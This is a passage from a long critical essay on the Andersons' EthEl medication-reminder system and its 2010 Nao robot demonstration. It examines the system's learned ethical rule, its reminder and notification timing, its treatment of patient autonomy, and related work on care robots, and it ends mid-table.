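A program needs a default for when neither accepting the refusal nor notifying is preferable. The Andersons say that EthEl considers another reminder when accepting the refusal is preferable to notifying. Taken literally, this would rule out the three o'clock reminder. It would also rule out the four o'clock reminder in their own case with some harm and some benefit, leaving fewer reminders than they describe. The program presumably treated "neither" as acceptance, which is a reasonable default but comes from the program's design rather than the rule.

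The opposite problem, in which the rule prefers both actions, does not arise at the moment of notification in any of the six-hour cases, but it can with other entries. Suppose a medicine prevents considerable harm that takes 24 hours to occur and brings a considerable benefit that takes eight hours to disappear. Exactly six hours after the dose, the differentials for notifying are (1, 3, −2), which satisfy both the harm and benefit clauses, and those for accepting are (−1, −3, 2), which satisfy the low-stakes clause. Five minutes later accepting no longer qualifies, so the contradiction makes no practical difference if the program checks for notification first.

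### Where the times come from

In every six-hour case that ends in a notification, autonomy is the last condition to be met. EthEl contacts the overseer when the level for notifying has risen from −2 to −1 and the level for accepting has fallen from +2 to +1. In the doctor's dilemma, −1 and +1 are the levels for a refusal that is not fully autonomous. In effect, EthEl at first treats the patient's refusal as one to respect, then gradually reclassifies it as less than fully autonomous.

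How long EthEl waits before sending a notification depends on the autonomy rate, which the Andersons set by hand. It depends much less on the learned minimum for harm. Raising that minimum from 1 to 2 delays the notification by half an hour in the six-hour case with some harm and considerable benefit at stake, and does not change the timing in the other six-hour cases.

The learned minimum for autonomy matters more. A minimum of −2.5 instead of −2 would give the same answers in the doctor's dilemma, but EthEl would notify the overseer at 2:15 instead of 3:00 when considerable harm is at stake. No ethicist had considered a case that could settle which time is better.

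The rule has even less influence on the spacing of the reminders, which a programmer could have calculated by division without using an ethical principle. Notification requires the autonomy levels of both actions to move by one. A reminder requires only the level for not reminding to move by one, and that level moves faster by a factor equal to the number of reminders. The gap between reminders is therefore the time to notification divided by the number of reminders. With considerable harm over six hours, the gap is three hours divided by four, or 45 minutes.

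The Andersons acknowledged some of this, saying they made "reasonable and liftable assumptions" about the numbers to make the prototype easier to build. But the rule they had learned from cases did not specify any number of hours, and most of the timing comes from those assumptions.

### The advantage over a fixed timer

An ordinary timer might remind the patient every hour and call the doctor after three refusals, whether the medicine prevents considerable harm within two hours or brings a small benefit over a day. EthEl would contact the doctor about the first medicine after one hour and would never contact anyone about the second.

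The Andersons compare EthEl with a system that contacts the overseer at the first refusal. They argue that any schedule less sensitive to the duties will sometimes remind the patient too rarely or notify too late, and at other times remind too often or notify too early. They argue from the system's design and do not report trying the schedules on patients. Their argument is convincing against a single fixed interval for all medicines, but less convincing against a doctor setting a sensible interval for each prescription.

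When the harm from a missed dose and the loss of its benefit take the same number of hours, EthEl notifies the overseer halfway through that period if the harm is considerable. If there is some harm and considerable benefit, it waits for two thirds of the period. In the remaining cases, it waits for the full period or never notifies the overseer. These times are set once the overseer has entered the five facts, and nothing the patient says changes them unless she takes the tablet.

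EthEl's advantage over the card is that the overseer only has to supply facts about a new medicine, not decide how much nagging it justifies. That could help a busy doctor and would make the treatment of different medicines more consistent.

The Andersons also mention that avoiding unnecessary calls leaves doctors more time for other patients. They describe this benefit as an ethical dimension that the system addresses implicitly. EthEl does not weigh it, because it has no information about the doctor's workload. It would send the same message at the same time however busy the doctor was.

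### Notifications that come too late

Some of EthEl's notification times are hard to defend even if every entry is correct. When missing a dose could cause some harm over six hours and the benefit of taking it is no more than moderate, EthEl notifies the overseer after six hours, when by its own calculation all the harm has occurred. When only a considerable benefit is at stake, EthEl also notifies the overseer of the refusal too late, just as the last of the benefit disappears.

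EthEl's timing is even odder when the medicine has only a small benefit. After the noon reminder, it waits until six o'clock to remind the patient again, when, by its own figures, the medicine can no longer help her. A reminder at three would have been no more intrusive and might have helped.

An overseer who knew this could enter four hours instead of six to get an earlier warning. But the entry would then no longer describe the medicine, and the overseer would be making the ethical judgment that EthEl was supposed to make.

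The formula for the autonomy rate produces another strange result when harm and benefit take different lengths of time. Suppose missing a dose could do considerable harm within six hours, while some benefit disappears over 24 hours. The maximum harm is greater than the maximum benefit, so the autonomy rate is the harm rate, and EthEl notifies the overseer after three hours. If the benefit is considerable instead, the two maximums are equal, so EthEl averages the fast harm rate with the slow benefit rate. The autonomy levels then change more slowly, and EthEl notifies the overseer after about four hours and 50 minutes, almost two hours later than before, even though the patient has more to lose. The problem does not arise in the Andersons' examples because they use six hours for both effects.

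### Wrong estimates and harm that does not grow steadily

EthEl cannot correct a mistaken entry, and its errors grow in proportion to the overseer's. If considerable harm would take six hours to occur but the overseer enters 12, EthEl sends its message after six hours instead of three. If the overseer also enters "some" harm instead of "considerable", and the benefit is no more than moderate, the message comes after 12 hours, so two fairly ordinary misjudgments make it four times as late. With mistakes in the other direction, EthEl would message the doctor about refusals that hardly matter.

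The scale is also coarse. A medicine that prevents a painful but temporary relapse might get a 2 for harm, the same as one that prevents a death. The overseer has to enter the maximum harm that could occur, but cannot separately enter how likely it is. For a rare but terrible complication, a doctor must either record the full harm, as if it were likely, or enter a lower number that understates its severity.

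Even with correct entries, EthEl can act at the wrong time, because it assumes that harm builds up at a constant rate from the moment the dose is due. Edith, the patient in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, can go another two or three hours without her medicine and come to no harm. EthEl cannot represent this grace period. If considerable harm occurred only in the last of six hours, EthEl would still contact the overseer after three, when the patient had not yet been harmed and might still take the tablet on her own.

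The reverse error is more dangerous. If most of the harm occurred in the first hour, EthEl would record only a sixth of it by one o'clock and wait another two hours before notifying anyone. The Andersons could have fixed this without changing the rule by letting the overseer enter a curve or a few points in time. But the overseer would then need to know much more about what happens after a missed dose, which may be hard to estimate for a particular patient.

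### Several medicines and tablets already taken

The five inputs describe one medicine, but many old people take several. The obvious extension is to run a separate copy of EthEl's calculation for each. A patient who refuses two medicines at noon, each of which prevents some harm over six hours, would then get two reminders at noon, two at two o'clock and two at four. Combining each pair might reduce it to a single interruption, but nothing in the calculation would make the machine do this.

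Calculating the harm of each refusal separately would also leave out any harm that the two cause together. If missing both medicines is considerably harmful, EthEl's own standard requires notifying the overseer after three hours, but recording "some" harm for each would delay the message until six. Some medicines also interact, so a patient may be right to refuse one after taking another. Schweitzer and Hoerbst's medication assistant, built on the Nao platform, included a check for drug interactions and a record of whether the patient had complied.

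EthEl also needs a record of that kind for a single medicine. The Andersons' flow chart has no step that checks whether the tablet is still in its packet. If the woman takes her antibiotic at 11:45 and then dismisses the reminder at noon, EthEl may treat this as a refusal. With the entries in the example, her doctor would get a message at four o'clock about a dose she had taken more than four hours earlier.

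She might also follow the reminder and take a second tablet. The duty levels cannot represent this danger, because reminding can only score higher on nonmaleficence as time passes. They also omit the danger of taking a late dose too close to the next one. For some medicines, the right advice after several hours is to skip the missed dose, but EthEl's case for a reminder only gets stronger.

Connecting EthEl to a smart pill box would prevent many mistaken reminders. Liang and colleagues (2023), in the journal *Smart Health*, describe pill boxes that give reminders and log medicine based on which pills someone has taken out. However, an empty compartment does not prove that the patient swallowed the pill.

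### The same schedule for every patient

EthEl gives two people with the same prescription the same reminders at the same times, even if one is grateful for them and the other finds them insulting. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, objects that the Andersons' system doesn't take the individual patient's values into account. One of her examples is how often a machine should intervene when someone is not moving. A person who is afraid of an accident may welcome frequent checks, while one who values independence may find them annoying.

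Misselhorn proposes a training phase in which the machine asks its user to choose between options in various scenarios and builds a profile of what matters to that person. The machine would keep adjusting the profile as the user commented on its decisions. EthEl could use such a profile without much redesign. For instance, the patient could influence the number of reminders, which now depends only on the harm and benefit of the medicine.

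## How the system treated the patient's autonomy

In the Andersons' original dilemma, the doctor must accept a patient's refusal of even a life-saving drug if the patient is competent, understands his situation, and nothing is distorting his judgment. It is hard to establish whether EthEl's patients could also refuse such a drug, because the Andersons published two versions of their principle that conflict on this point.

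### Two wordings of one principle

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* quotes the wording from 2006 and 2007, under which a health-care worker should challenge a patient's decision "if it isn't fully autonomous" and either some harm or a severe loss of benefit is at stake. Under the wording in Scientific American, a health care robot should challenge a decision "whenever doing otherwise would fail to prevent harm" or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. In this version the stakes alone justify a challenge, and the only mention of autonomy is an acknowledgment that the challenge violates it.

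The article also describes the patient as "assumed to be adult and competent". This assumption does not replace the missing condition, since a competent person can still make a decision that is not fully autonomous. If anything, it makes the omission harder to explain, because competent adults are the most likely to refuse a medicine for good reasons of their own.

In the doctor's dilemma, the 2010 wording would give the wrong answer by the Andersons' own standard in seven of the 18 cases, all of which involve a fully autonomous refusal. One of the seven, the case of the religious man with the fatal infection, was among the four training cases, so a program that had to fit those four could not have produced the 2010 wording.

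Yet the article presents that sentence as the output of the learning algorithm. It describes the reminder scenario and then says that the Andersons gave the algorithm information about particular cases. They may have retrained the program on reminder cases, or they may have condensed several years of work to fit a magazine article. The second explanation seems more likely, because the rest of the article's account, including the overseer's five entries and the duty levels that change over time, matches the earlier software.

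### What the rule does with a fully autonomous refusal

Suppose EthEl had reliable information that the woman with the noon antibiotic understands the risk and is refusing for settled reasons of her own. Her refusal would be fully autonomous, and the autonomy levels should not change during the afternoon. Reminding her again would score −1 and leaving her alone +2, so the autonomy differential for another reminder would stay at −3.

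No clause of the learned rule accepts an autonomy differential of −3, since even the most lenient ones require at least −2. By eight in the evening, when all the harm has occurred, the differentials for reminding her are (4, 2, −3), which still satisfy no clause. Raising the benefit to its maximum would not help, because a high score on one duty cannot make up for missing the minimum on another. Notifying the doctor falls even further short, since its autonomy differential starts at −4.

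With those levels, EthEl would remind her once, at noon, because the doctor had ordered it. It would then leave her alone however ill she became.

EthEl sends reminders and notifications, so it must have used a different assumption about the patient. The table applies the learned rule to the noon antibiotic under three assumptions. For a refusal that is less than fully autonomous, it uses the levels from the doctor's dilemma, −1 for challenging the refusal and +1 for accepting it.

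| Assumption about the refusal | When the machine contacts the doctor |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous throughout | Never |
| Less than fully autonomous from noon | 2:00 |
| Less and less autonomous as time passes (EthEl) | 4:00 |

Four o'clock is not the right time to message the doctor about either kind of refusal. If the woman's decision is fully autonomous, the doctor should not get a message at all, and if it is not, the message comes two hours later than the rule would allow. Waiting can still be a sensible compromise when nobody knows which kind of refusal it is, and it gives her two more hours to change her mind. But a nurse would spend some of that time finding out why she had refused, and EthEl has no step for doing so.

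### Suspicion that grows with the harm

The Andersons let the autonomy levels change because, they argued, mounting harm makes it more likely that something is wrong with the patient's decision. The argument has some merit, since few people let an infection spread for no reason, and the infection may bring pain or confusion, which are internal constraints on a decision. The idea also resembles Buchanan and Brock's sliding scale for competence.

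However, a doctor who uses the sliding scale talks to the patient before deciding that she doesn't meet its standard. EthEl works from the figures for the drug, so a refusal becomes suspect at the same rate whether the patient is frightened of tablets or has thought about the matter for a month. The inference also fails in the Andersons' own example, because the religious man's beliefs are just as long-standing when his infection is severe as when it was mild.

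*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* concludes, while allowing that it may have misunderstood the Andersons, that EthEl "will never over-ride a fully autonomous patient's decisions". It makes this a main point of contrast with HedonMed, an imagined future program that would aim for an acceptable level of welfare and would override a patient's autonomy on the rare occasions when her welfare required it. The conclusion describes EthEl's rule correctly but not the program, which cannot recognise a fully autonomous patient and after a few hours handles her refusal like anyone else's. In practice, EthEl is closer to HedonMed than the contrast suggests, though HedonMed would at least have information about the patient's state of mind.

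Under the published timing method, EthEl kept the learned rule, including its conditions on autonomy, but the Andersons gave it levels under which any refusal with enough at stake eventually counts as less than fully autonomous. The condition in the 2007 wording therefore has no practical effect, and the 2010 sentence describes the machine fairly accurately, whatever its faults as a summary of the training cases. When the harm and the loss of benefit take the same number of hours, EthEl eventually notifies the overseer whenever some harm or a considerable benefit is at stake, and never otherwise.

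It is less clear whether the Andersons dropped the condition for this reason or simply to save words. The Scientific American article also doesn't explain what the robot should do about a patient like the religious man. It says that the robot can accept a refusal, and that reminding too often or notifying too soon would violate the patient's autonomy. Both violations concern timing. A patient whose medicine prevents harm can delay the message to her doctor for some hours, but she can prevent it only by taking the tablet.

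### Is notifying the doctor like trying again?

To use the learned rule in EthEl, the Andersons treated notifying the overseer as the counterpart of trying again to change the patient's mind. Both are alternatives to accepting the patient's refusal.

But a doctor who tries again is talking to the patient, who can reply, explain herself or end the conversation. The doctor already knows about the refusal, so nobody learns anything the patient has not told them. With a notification, someone who did not know about the refusal learns of it without the patient taking part.

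The best reason to accept the analogy is that EthEl is only passing a hard question to a human being who can answer it. The doctor who receives the message can ring the woman, ask why she is refusing and judge whether her decision is fully autonomous. If she has a good reason, the doctor can accept it. That conversation is much closer to the Andersons' original dilemma than a fourth identical reminder, which would give her no new reason to take the tablet.

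This argument works well when the overseer is the doctor who prescribed the medicine and has a duty of confidentiality. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* also lists care-home staff, spouses and other relatives among the people EthEl might notify. Notifying a son that his mother has refused her antidepressant may reveal to him that she was taking one. EthEl's autonomy level for notifying starts at −2 regardless of who receives the message.

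The prospect of a message can also change what the patient does. If she knows that her daughter will hear about every serious refusal, she may take the tablet just to avoid the phone call. By the Andersons' definition, pressure from other people can make a decision less than fully autonomous. The machine would record that she had complied, although she was no more persuaded than before. She might also falsely tell it she had taken the tablet, and the doctor would then know less than without the machine.

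The Andersons recognised that notifying is the greater intrusion, so it starts at −2 while a reminder scores −1. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives a similar ranking for a later robot, with −1 for warning the patient and −2 for notifying. In EthEl, though, the −2 shrinks as the hours pass. At four o'clock in the antibiotic example, notifying the doctor scores −1, the same as a reminder, although the message discloses just as much as it would have at noon.

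That shrinking greatly affects when EthEl notifies the doctor. If the level for notifying stayed at −2 and everything else changed as before, the differential would not reach −2 until the level for accepting the refusal fell to 0, at eight in the evening. By then, according to the doctor's figures, all the harm would have occurred. EthEl can warn the doctor in time to be useful partly because it eventually scores a disclosure as no worse than another attempt at persuasion.

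### Consent to being reported

Hooker and Kim think the Andersons were wrong to count notification as a violation of autonomy. They discuss a medicine that would only make the patient a little more comfortable. In that case, notifying scores (0, 1, −2) for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, and not notifying scores (0, −1, 2). They looked in Buchanan and Brock's book for a justification of the autonomy scores and found only the authors' expert opinion.

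On their account, one agent violates another's autonomy by interfering with the other's plans of action, for example through coercion or injury. A patient may prefer that her supervisor not find out about a refusal, but that preference is not a plan of action. If she plans not to report the refusal herself, the machine's message does not stop her from carrying out that plan. The message would interfere with her plans if a refusal meant losing a privilege she intended to use. Even then, it would not violate her autonomy if she had known this when she entered the institution and had given informed consent.

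This conclusion seems hasty, because people do make plans that depend on who knows what. The woman might intend to stop her tablets for two days, see whether her dizziness goes away, and then discuss it with her doctor. A message on the first afternoon could interfere with that plan without physically preventing her from doing anything. Even if Hooker and Kim are right about autonomy, the disclosure may still invade her privacy, and EthEl has no duty level for privacy.

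Their remedy is more convincing than their definition. They would let the machine notify a supervisor only if the patient agreed beforehand, understands the consequences and had a realistic alternative to agreeing. They suggest that staff discuss it with her, since giving her a pile of papers to sign may not be enough. This would address much of the privacy objection, because she would know who receives the messages and could refuse to have them sent to her son. She would still be under pressure to comply, but she would at least have chosen to accept it.

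EthEl has no input for an agreement between the patient and doctor, since all five of its inputs concern the medicine. The Andersons may have expected the two to reach one before anyone turned the system on, but the rule would then need to take it into account.

The same issue arises with products now in people's homes. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) describes ElliQ, a table-top companion robot that can track its user's medications and notify a caregiver if the user is not feeling well.

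### The robot that asked for an empty pill box

Michael Anderson had firm views about paternalism in machines built by others. In November 2008, a machine ethics panel discussed a video of a simple mobile robot that could do little except set and give reminders. The panel took place at the symposium where the Andersons presented their EthEl paper. Anderson (2008) listed what he found wrong with the robot in a blog post, *Machine Ethics Panel at the AAAI 2008 Fall Symposium*.

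The robot asked a woman whether she had taken her medication, asked her to show it her empty pill box, and then lectured her on how important it was to take the medicine. Anderson conceded that the video gave little background, but he thought that if the woman was a competent adult, such "paternalistic behavior" was uncalled for and showed little respect for her autonomy. A relative was also watching over the internet. The video didn't show that the woman had agreed to this or even knew about it, and Anderson had the distinct impression that it violated her privacy.

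Anderson also objected to a scene in which the woman had guests and told the robot to go away. It replied that she no longer loved it, which amused the guests. He complained that the remark encouraged a vulnerable person to expect a loving relationship that the machine could not provide.

These criticisms are reasonable, but some of them apply to EthEl as well. Anderson objected that the relative was watching without the woman's apparent agreement, and EthEl could report a refusal to an overseer without asking the patient. EthEl would be less intrusive, since it would pass on a single fact, and only after the stakes had become serious, while the relative could see the whole exchange. That might not be much reassurance to a patient who wanted to keep her refusal private.

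Anderson also judged the lecture by a stricter standard than the learned rule sets. He objected to it on the assumption that the woman was competent, but the rule calls for another attempt to persuade a competent patient if her refusal is not fully autonomous and some harm is at stake. A short talk about why the medicine matters could be such an attempt. Anderson's objection is stronger if the woman had not refused anything, because the robot would then have been checking up on her and lecturing her for no reason. Nothing in his description suggests that she had refused.

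Looking at the pill box, unlike EthEl's approach, provides some evidence of whether the patient has taken the tablet. EthEl spares patients the indignity of having the box checked, but it can then report a patient to her doctor for missing a dose that she took fifteen minutes early, so some patients would probably prefer to show the box.

### The case for believing a refusal

The philosophers Heather Draper and Tom Sorell start from the opposite presumption to the one built into EthEl. They worked on ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot robot as a home companion for older people who need some help but have no significant cognitive impairment. Their ethical framework for the project includes values such as independence, safety and social connectedness, but they give priority to autonomy.

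They argue that an older person is as much an adult as a younger one. Nobody thinks that a man of forty who is forgetful or walks with difficulty has lost the right to run his own life and make his own mistakes. Treating a woman of eighty differently therefore requires showing that something makes her less able to decide, and frailty is not enough. The robot should sometimes respect her choice even when it leads to some harm. For example, if she would rather risk a bruise than use a walking frame, the robot should let her.

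For medication, this favours a machine that tells the patient she has missed a tablet and lets her decide what to do. A robot should not normally report on its user to outsiders without her permission. Draper and Sorell allow exceptions for grave danger. They think a robot should not obey a request to drop its user from a balcony, because it could not tell whether the request was competent and autonomous.

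EthEl cannot determine this about a refusal either, so its designers might claim the same exception for a life-saving drug. But the balcony case is different in an important way, because the robot itself would cause the death and there would be no time to ask questions. A patient who refuses a tablet is deciding what to put into her own body, and there are usually some hours to talk to her.

*What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding* reports what older people thought about conflicts of this kind. Draper, Sorell and colleagues held nine focus groups with 55 older people in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and asked them about imaginary householders who disagreed with their robots. Participants generally gave the householder's wishes great weight, but many accepted some persuasion. For example, they thought it was fine to encourage a man to try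 an online fishing forum as long as he could still say no.

Reminders were popular, including reminders to take medicine. Draper and colleagues suggest this is because a reminder helps someone carry out her own plans without deciding them for her. That is a good justification for EthEl's noon reminder but a poor one for the reminders after a refusal, because by then the patient may have a different plan.

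Participants were more divided about reporting. Some were happy for health professionals to see data the robot had collected. In another scenario, a man called Louis did not want the robot to alert anyone when he fell. The participants sympathised with his wish to try to get up by himself but were uncomfortable with letting him program the robot never to call for help. They did not agree on how serious a situation had to be before the robot should override him. EthEl needs such a threshold, which the Andersons obtained from a formula.

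Some participants also felt that a person who accepted a robot for her health had agreed to cooperate with it. Draper and colleagues partly agree. They think the provider may take the robot away if the householder persistently refuses to cooperate, but that neither the robot nor anyone else should compel her. On this view, a patient who agreed to have EthEl in her home would have agreed to hear its reminders, but she could still refuse the tablets.

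Draper and colleagues conclude that one would need "special reasons" not to take an older adult's clear refusal as an autonomous preference. EthEl is close to this position at noon, when it gives the highest score to leaving the patient alone. But unlike them, it treats the passage of time as a special reason if the medicine is important, even when the patient has repeated the same answer all afternoon.

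### Help that matches the need

Occupational therapists help people manage everyday activities such as washing, cooking and sorting their pills, and have had to work out in practice how much help is too much. In *Supporting Human Autonomy in a Robot-Assisted Medication Sorting Task*, Wilson, Lee and colleagues (2018) set out the profession's principles for robot designers. Dignity means treating the client with respect in every interaction. Autonomy covers her choices and confidentiality, and includes depending as little as possible on other people and devices. As long as she is able to, she should judge for herself how to follow a medication regime, what time of day suits her for a medicine and when to see a doctor.

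The last of these fits poorly with EthEl, which in effect decides for the patient when her doctor should get involved. But the therapists' principles do not resolve the conflict. Under them, the therapist should also guide the client towards following essential medical plans, and they do not specify what to do when the client understands the guidance and still says no.

Wilson and colleagues are more specific about how to increase the help. A standard manual for assessing self-care describes nine levels of assistance, from verbal encouragement at level 1 to doing the whole task for the client at level 9. Too much help makes people dependent, while too little can leave them unable to act on their own decisions, so the therapist gives only as much as the client needs. Wilson and colleagues limited their pill-sorting robot to the first four levels. After a single mistake, it might ask whether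 the person had meant to do that, and it would point to the misplaced pill only after several.

EthEl has only two kinds of response, a reminder and a message to the overseer. It chooses between them based on the estimated harm from the missed dose, whereas the therapists' scale depends on what the person is having trouble with. A patient who keeps forgetting might need a reminder at a better time, while one who can't open the packet needs someone to open it. EthEl would send both of them the same reminders and then contact the doctor.

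Wilson and colleagues also showed pictures of Nao to four occupational therapists. The therapists liked it because it was small and could sit at the client's eye level. They warned that a robot that was larger or looked down at the client might intimidate her or appear to have power over her.

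## What the Nao robot did in 2010

In 2010 the Andersons put EthEl's rule on a Nao, so the therapists' remarks about size apply directly to their demonstration. Aldebaran Robotics, a French company, made the robot and supplied software for moving, speaking and sensing.

### A small robot with four microphones

A Nao is just under two feet tall. The later version 6 measures 58 centimetres and weighs 4.5 kilograms. UConn Today called the Andersons' robot toddler-sized, but a Nao is only about as long as a two-month-old baby. By about 2018 a Nao cost roughly $9,000, according to the Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values*.

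Nao was too short to reach the top of an ordinary table from the floor, so someone would have had to leave the medicine lower down. The trade news site AZoRobotics reported that Nao walked on tabletops and could grasp objects such as pill bottles. A robot standing on a table can reach medicine there, but it cannot follow a patient into the next room. Opening a bottle and taking out one tablet is also much harder than grasping the bottle, and nobody claimed that the Andersons' Nao did so.

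The robot has cameras and microphones for finding people. *ALSoundLocalization*, a page from a later manual for NAOqi, the robot's own software, explains how Nao works out the direction of a loud sound. The sound reaches each of Nao's four microphones at a slightly different time, and the software calculates a direction from the delays. Sound takes about 0.3 milliseconds to travel ten centimetres, so the delay between two microphones that far apart can never be longer than that. The method gives the direction of a noise but doesn't identify it, so a shout and a slammed door may produce much the same result.

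### The reminder sequence

The Andersons gave their fullest account of the robot's abilities in Scientific American. Nao could find a patient who was due a reminder, walk towards her, bring her the medicine, talk with her in ordinary language and e-mail the overseer when necessary. The overseer first entered the same facts about the medicine that EthEl used.

If Nao kept the earlier software's timing, it would walk up to the woman at noon with her antibiotic tablets and tell her it was time to take one. If she kept refusing, it would return at one, two and three o'clock, and at four it would e-mail her doctor instead.

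The Andersons wrote about what the robot was "capable of" but did not describe a full run. They did not report how many times they tried the sequence, how often the robot found the right person or how often it misheard an answer. Their article is therefore evidence that Nao had these abilities, but it does not show how well they worked together.

The published method also leaves out how the conversation went. Its rule uses only whether the patient is going to take the medicine. "No", "not now" and "it makes me sick" are very different answers, and a doctor would follow up the last one immediately, but the method treats all three as refusals. Even if the robot could hold a much better conversation, the method would have no way to represent the other things it learned.

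According to the Andersons, Nao could choose among "only a few possible options", such as reminding the patient again or accepting her decision. The magazine's illustration makes the demonstration look broader than it was. It shows a robot rating its options on doing good, preventing harm and being fair, then delivering medicine before dealing with one resident's request for food and another's for the television remote. Nao's principle dealt with autonomy instead of fairness, and Nao did not choose between residents.

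### What came with the robot and what the Andersons added

The Andersons did not publish a breakdown of Nao's program, but the robot's standard features suggest the division in this table.

| Ability | What the robot's own software supplied | What the reminder task added |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the patient | Vision, hearing and the direction of loud sounds | Whom to look for |
| Walking to her | Walking and balance | When to set off and where to stop |
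| Bringing the medicine | Control of the arms and hands | Which object to pick up |
| Talking with her | Speech and speech recognition | What to say, and which answers count as a refusal |
| E-mailing the overseer | A network connection | The address and the message |
| Choosing whether to wait, remind or notify | Nothing | The Andersons' rule and their timing method |

Only the last row involves the ethical principle. Most of the right-hand column is ordinary programming that any robot that delivers medicine would need, regardless of its designers' views on autonomy.

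A diagram of the Andersons' later robot, in 2017 slides by Anderson and colleagues, shows a similar separation. It presents the principle as one component, which picks the ethically preferable action, and labels NAOqi and a behaviour-control program called Playful separately. The 2010 robot may have had a simpler arrangement, but it must also have separated the principle from the software that controlled its movement, because a rule about differentials cannot move a robot by itself.

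Other teams have built the physical part. Crisóstomo, Ferreira and Filipe (2020) programmed a Nao to walk to an elderly person, identify her face and detect the packaging of her medicine, adding the computer-vision library OpenCV and a database of people, prescriptions and times. What "finding a patient" involves depends on the setting. In a room with one person, a robot can walk towards the only face it sees, but in a care home it has to know whose tablets it is carrying. The Andersons did not specify which of these their Nao could do.

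Schweitzer and Hoerbst also used Nao as an off-the-shelf platform for their medication assistant, which guided the patient through every step of taking a medicine. A Nao can therefore deliver reminders without the Andersons' rule, which EthEl had already applied before the 2010 Nao demonstration.

The robot's charm comes entirely from the Nao platform. When Michael Anderson took a Nao out of its shipping box, it looked around and said, "I think I'm going to like it here", according to the Great Bend Tribune. The Andersons had not programmed it yet, so the remark must have come with the robot. People who hear a machine talk like this may well credit it with more understanding than a four-clause rule can provide.

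### What kind of demonstration it was

The Andersons called their work "a first demonstration", and nothing in the accounts from 2010 suggests anything larger. No named patient, care home or hospital appears in them, and neither does a trial. It is unclear where the Andersons ran the robot, although both universities claimed a part in the work. It is also unclear whether the bottle held real medicine and whether one of the researchers played the patient. The Andersons deployed the principle only in the sense that they installed it on a Nao robot and showed it working.

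By then, another small robot had more experience with patients. Ubergizmo's *Building an Ethical Robot* (2011) reported that PaPeRo, a communication robot from the Japanese company NEC, had already undergone field trials with hospital patients in a similar role. This comparison does not cover how either robot handled a refusal.

UConn Today published a video called *The Ethical Robot* with its report on 8 November 2010. People had watched it more than 10,000 times by the time UConn Today reissued the story on 23 November. Many of them probably knew the project only from this short video, which is a poor way to judge a rule whose main feature is how long it makes the robot wait.

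In the Andersons' six-hour examples, the earliest message to the overseer goes out after three hours. That is too long for a demonstration, and the Andersons did not explain how they handled time in theirs. They could have entered shorter periods, because the schedule shrinks in proportion. If considerable harm took 40 minutes to occur instead of six hours, the reminders would come every five minutes and the message would go out after 20 minutes.

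This schedule cannot get any shorter without other changes. EthEl checks every five minutes whether to remind the patient, so with shorter entries it would skip some of the four reminders. If Nao checked at the same interval, a complete run in two or three minutes would have required a faster clock, an edited recording or duty levels set by hand. Any of these is a fair way to show that a rule works, but none could show how a person feels about a robot that has been coming back all afternoon.

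Sharkles (2010), in *Building an Ethical Robot*, a blog post based on a story in *The Boston Globe*, wrote that the Andersons had worked with some of their students. Sharkles does not specify who programmed the walking, the speech or the e-mail. The *Great Bend Tribune* credits the roboticist Vincent Berenz with putting the program on Nao, but the reports from 2010 do not mention him. The newspaper probably confused the first demonstration with his later work with the Andersons.

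In a later statement for Franz, the company whose programming tools he used, Michael Anderson described the Nao work as "preliminary" to GenEth, a more general program for deriving ethical principles from cases.

### A cry for help and a study of autism

The press reported two other projects with Nao besides the reminders. In one, students worked on getting the robot to recognise sounds, such as a patient crying out for help. Timothy Becker, one of the students, told reporters that the robot would have to work out whether a sound was good or bad and whether it needed to act.

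Telling a cry for help from laughter or a television is harder than locating the sound, which Nao's own software could do. Becker pursued the subject of perception further in *A General Perceptual Model for Eldercare Robots*, a paper for the 2011 San Francisco workshop where the Andersons presented theirs. The workshop's entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *25th AAAI Workshop* (2011), lists him as the sole author.

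Even if the robot had recognised a cry for help, its reminder decision would not have changed, because all the overseer's entries concern a medicine and the program had no way to weigh a patient's distress against the next dose. The imagined EthEl in the Andersons' magazine article can do this, and it interrupts its rounds to find a nurse. A real version would have needed both Becker's kind of perception and a broader principle.

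In the other project, researchers at the University of Connecticut's Center for Health, Intervention, and Prevention were studying whether Nao could help children with autism improve their movement and social communication. This project seems to have had little to do with the Andersons' rule, although AZoRobotics and Sharkles both describe all three projects as focused on medical ethics. Any therapeutic benefit to the children would have come from the robot's body and behaviour.

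### What a body added

*Machine Ethics in Scientific American* (2010), a post on the Moral Machines blog, identified Nao as the first robotic implementation of the Andersons' work on EthEl. A reader commenting on Sharkles's post liked the idea of medication reminders but asked whether the task really required "a full scale robot". The decision itself did not require one. If Nao used EthEl's method unchanged, a desktop computer with the same entries and the same answers from the patient would have contacted the doctor at the same time.

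The robot's body did help with the steps before the decision. A patient may miss a beep from the kitchen because she is in the garden, or hear it but stay in her chair because her knees hurt and the tablets are upstairs. A robot that finds her and brings the tablets removes both obstacles. For some patients, this might matter more than anything in the rule, because they were never refusing their medication.

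Having a robot bring the medicine also changes what a refusal means. A patient who says no to a robot holding out her medicine has probably made a choice, while one who doesn't respond to a beep may have forgotten. A refusal given to Nao should therefore have been better evidence of what the patient wanted than silence from another room. The published method does not use this difference, and after a few hours it gives a clear refusal no more weight than a missed beep.

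A body can also make a reminder more intrusive, because a machine that has crossed the room and is waiting for an answer is much harder to ignore than a message on a screen. The rule scores both reminders at −1 for autonomy. It also covers only the moments when the robot speaks, not what it should do in between. If Nao stays beside the woman's chair from one o'clock until two with the bottle in its hand, it is arguably reminding her the whole time, although the program counts one reminder. The programmer has to decide that the robot should put the bottle down and leave.

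Walking to the patient also adds new ways for a reminder to fail. The robot may fall over on the way, or the patient may have gone out for lunch. In either case she hasn't refused anything, but the dose is still late and the harm may still be building up. If the program records a refusal, her doctor eventually gets a false report, but if it records nothing, nobody learns that she missed the reminder.

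If Nao could not find the patient, it would be sensible to send the overseer a different message reporting that. This message would not challenge any decision the patient had made, so there would be less reason to delay it for hours. It could score 0 for autonomy, but the Andersons derived their rule from a dilemma in which the patient had always refused. They did not describe what Nao should do when it had nobody to ask.

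## The claim to be the first ethical robot, and how the press reported it

The Andersons presented Nao as the first robot of its kind. Their October 2010 article in Scientific American contains five different wordings of the claim, which differ on what kind that was.

| Place in the printed article | Wording |
|---|---|
| Main text | "to our knowledge, it is the first robot to rely on an ethical principle" |
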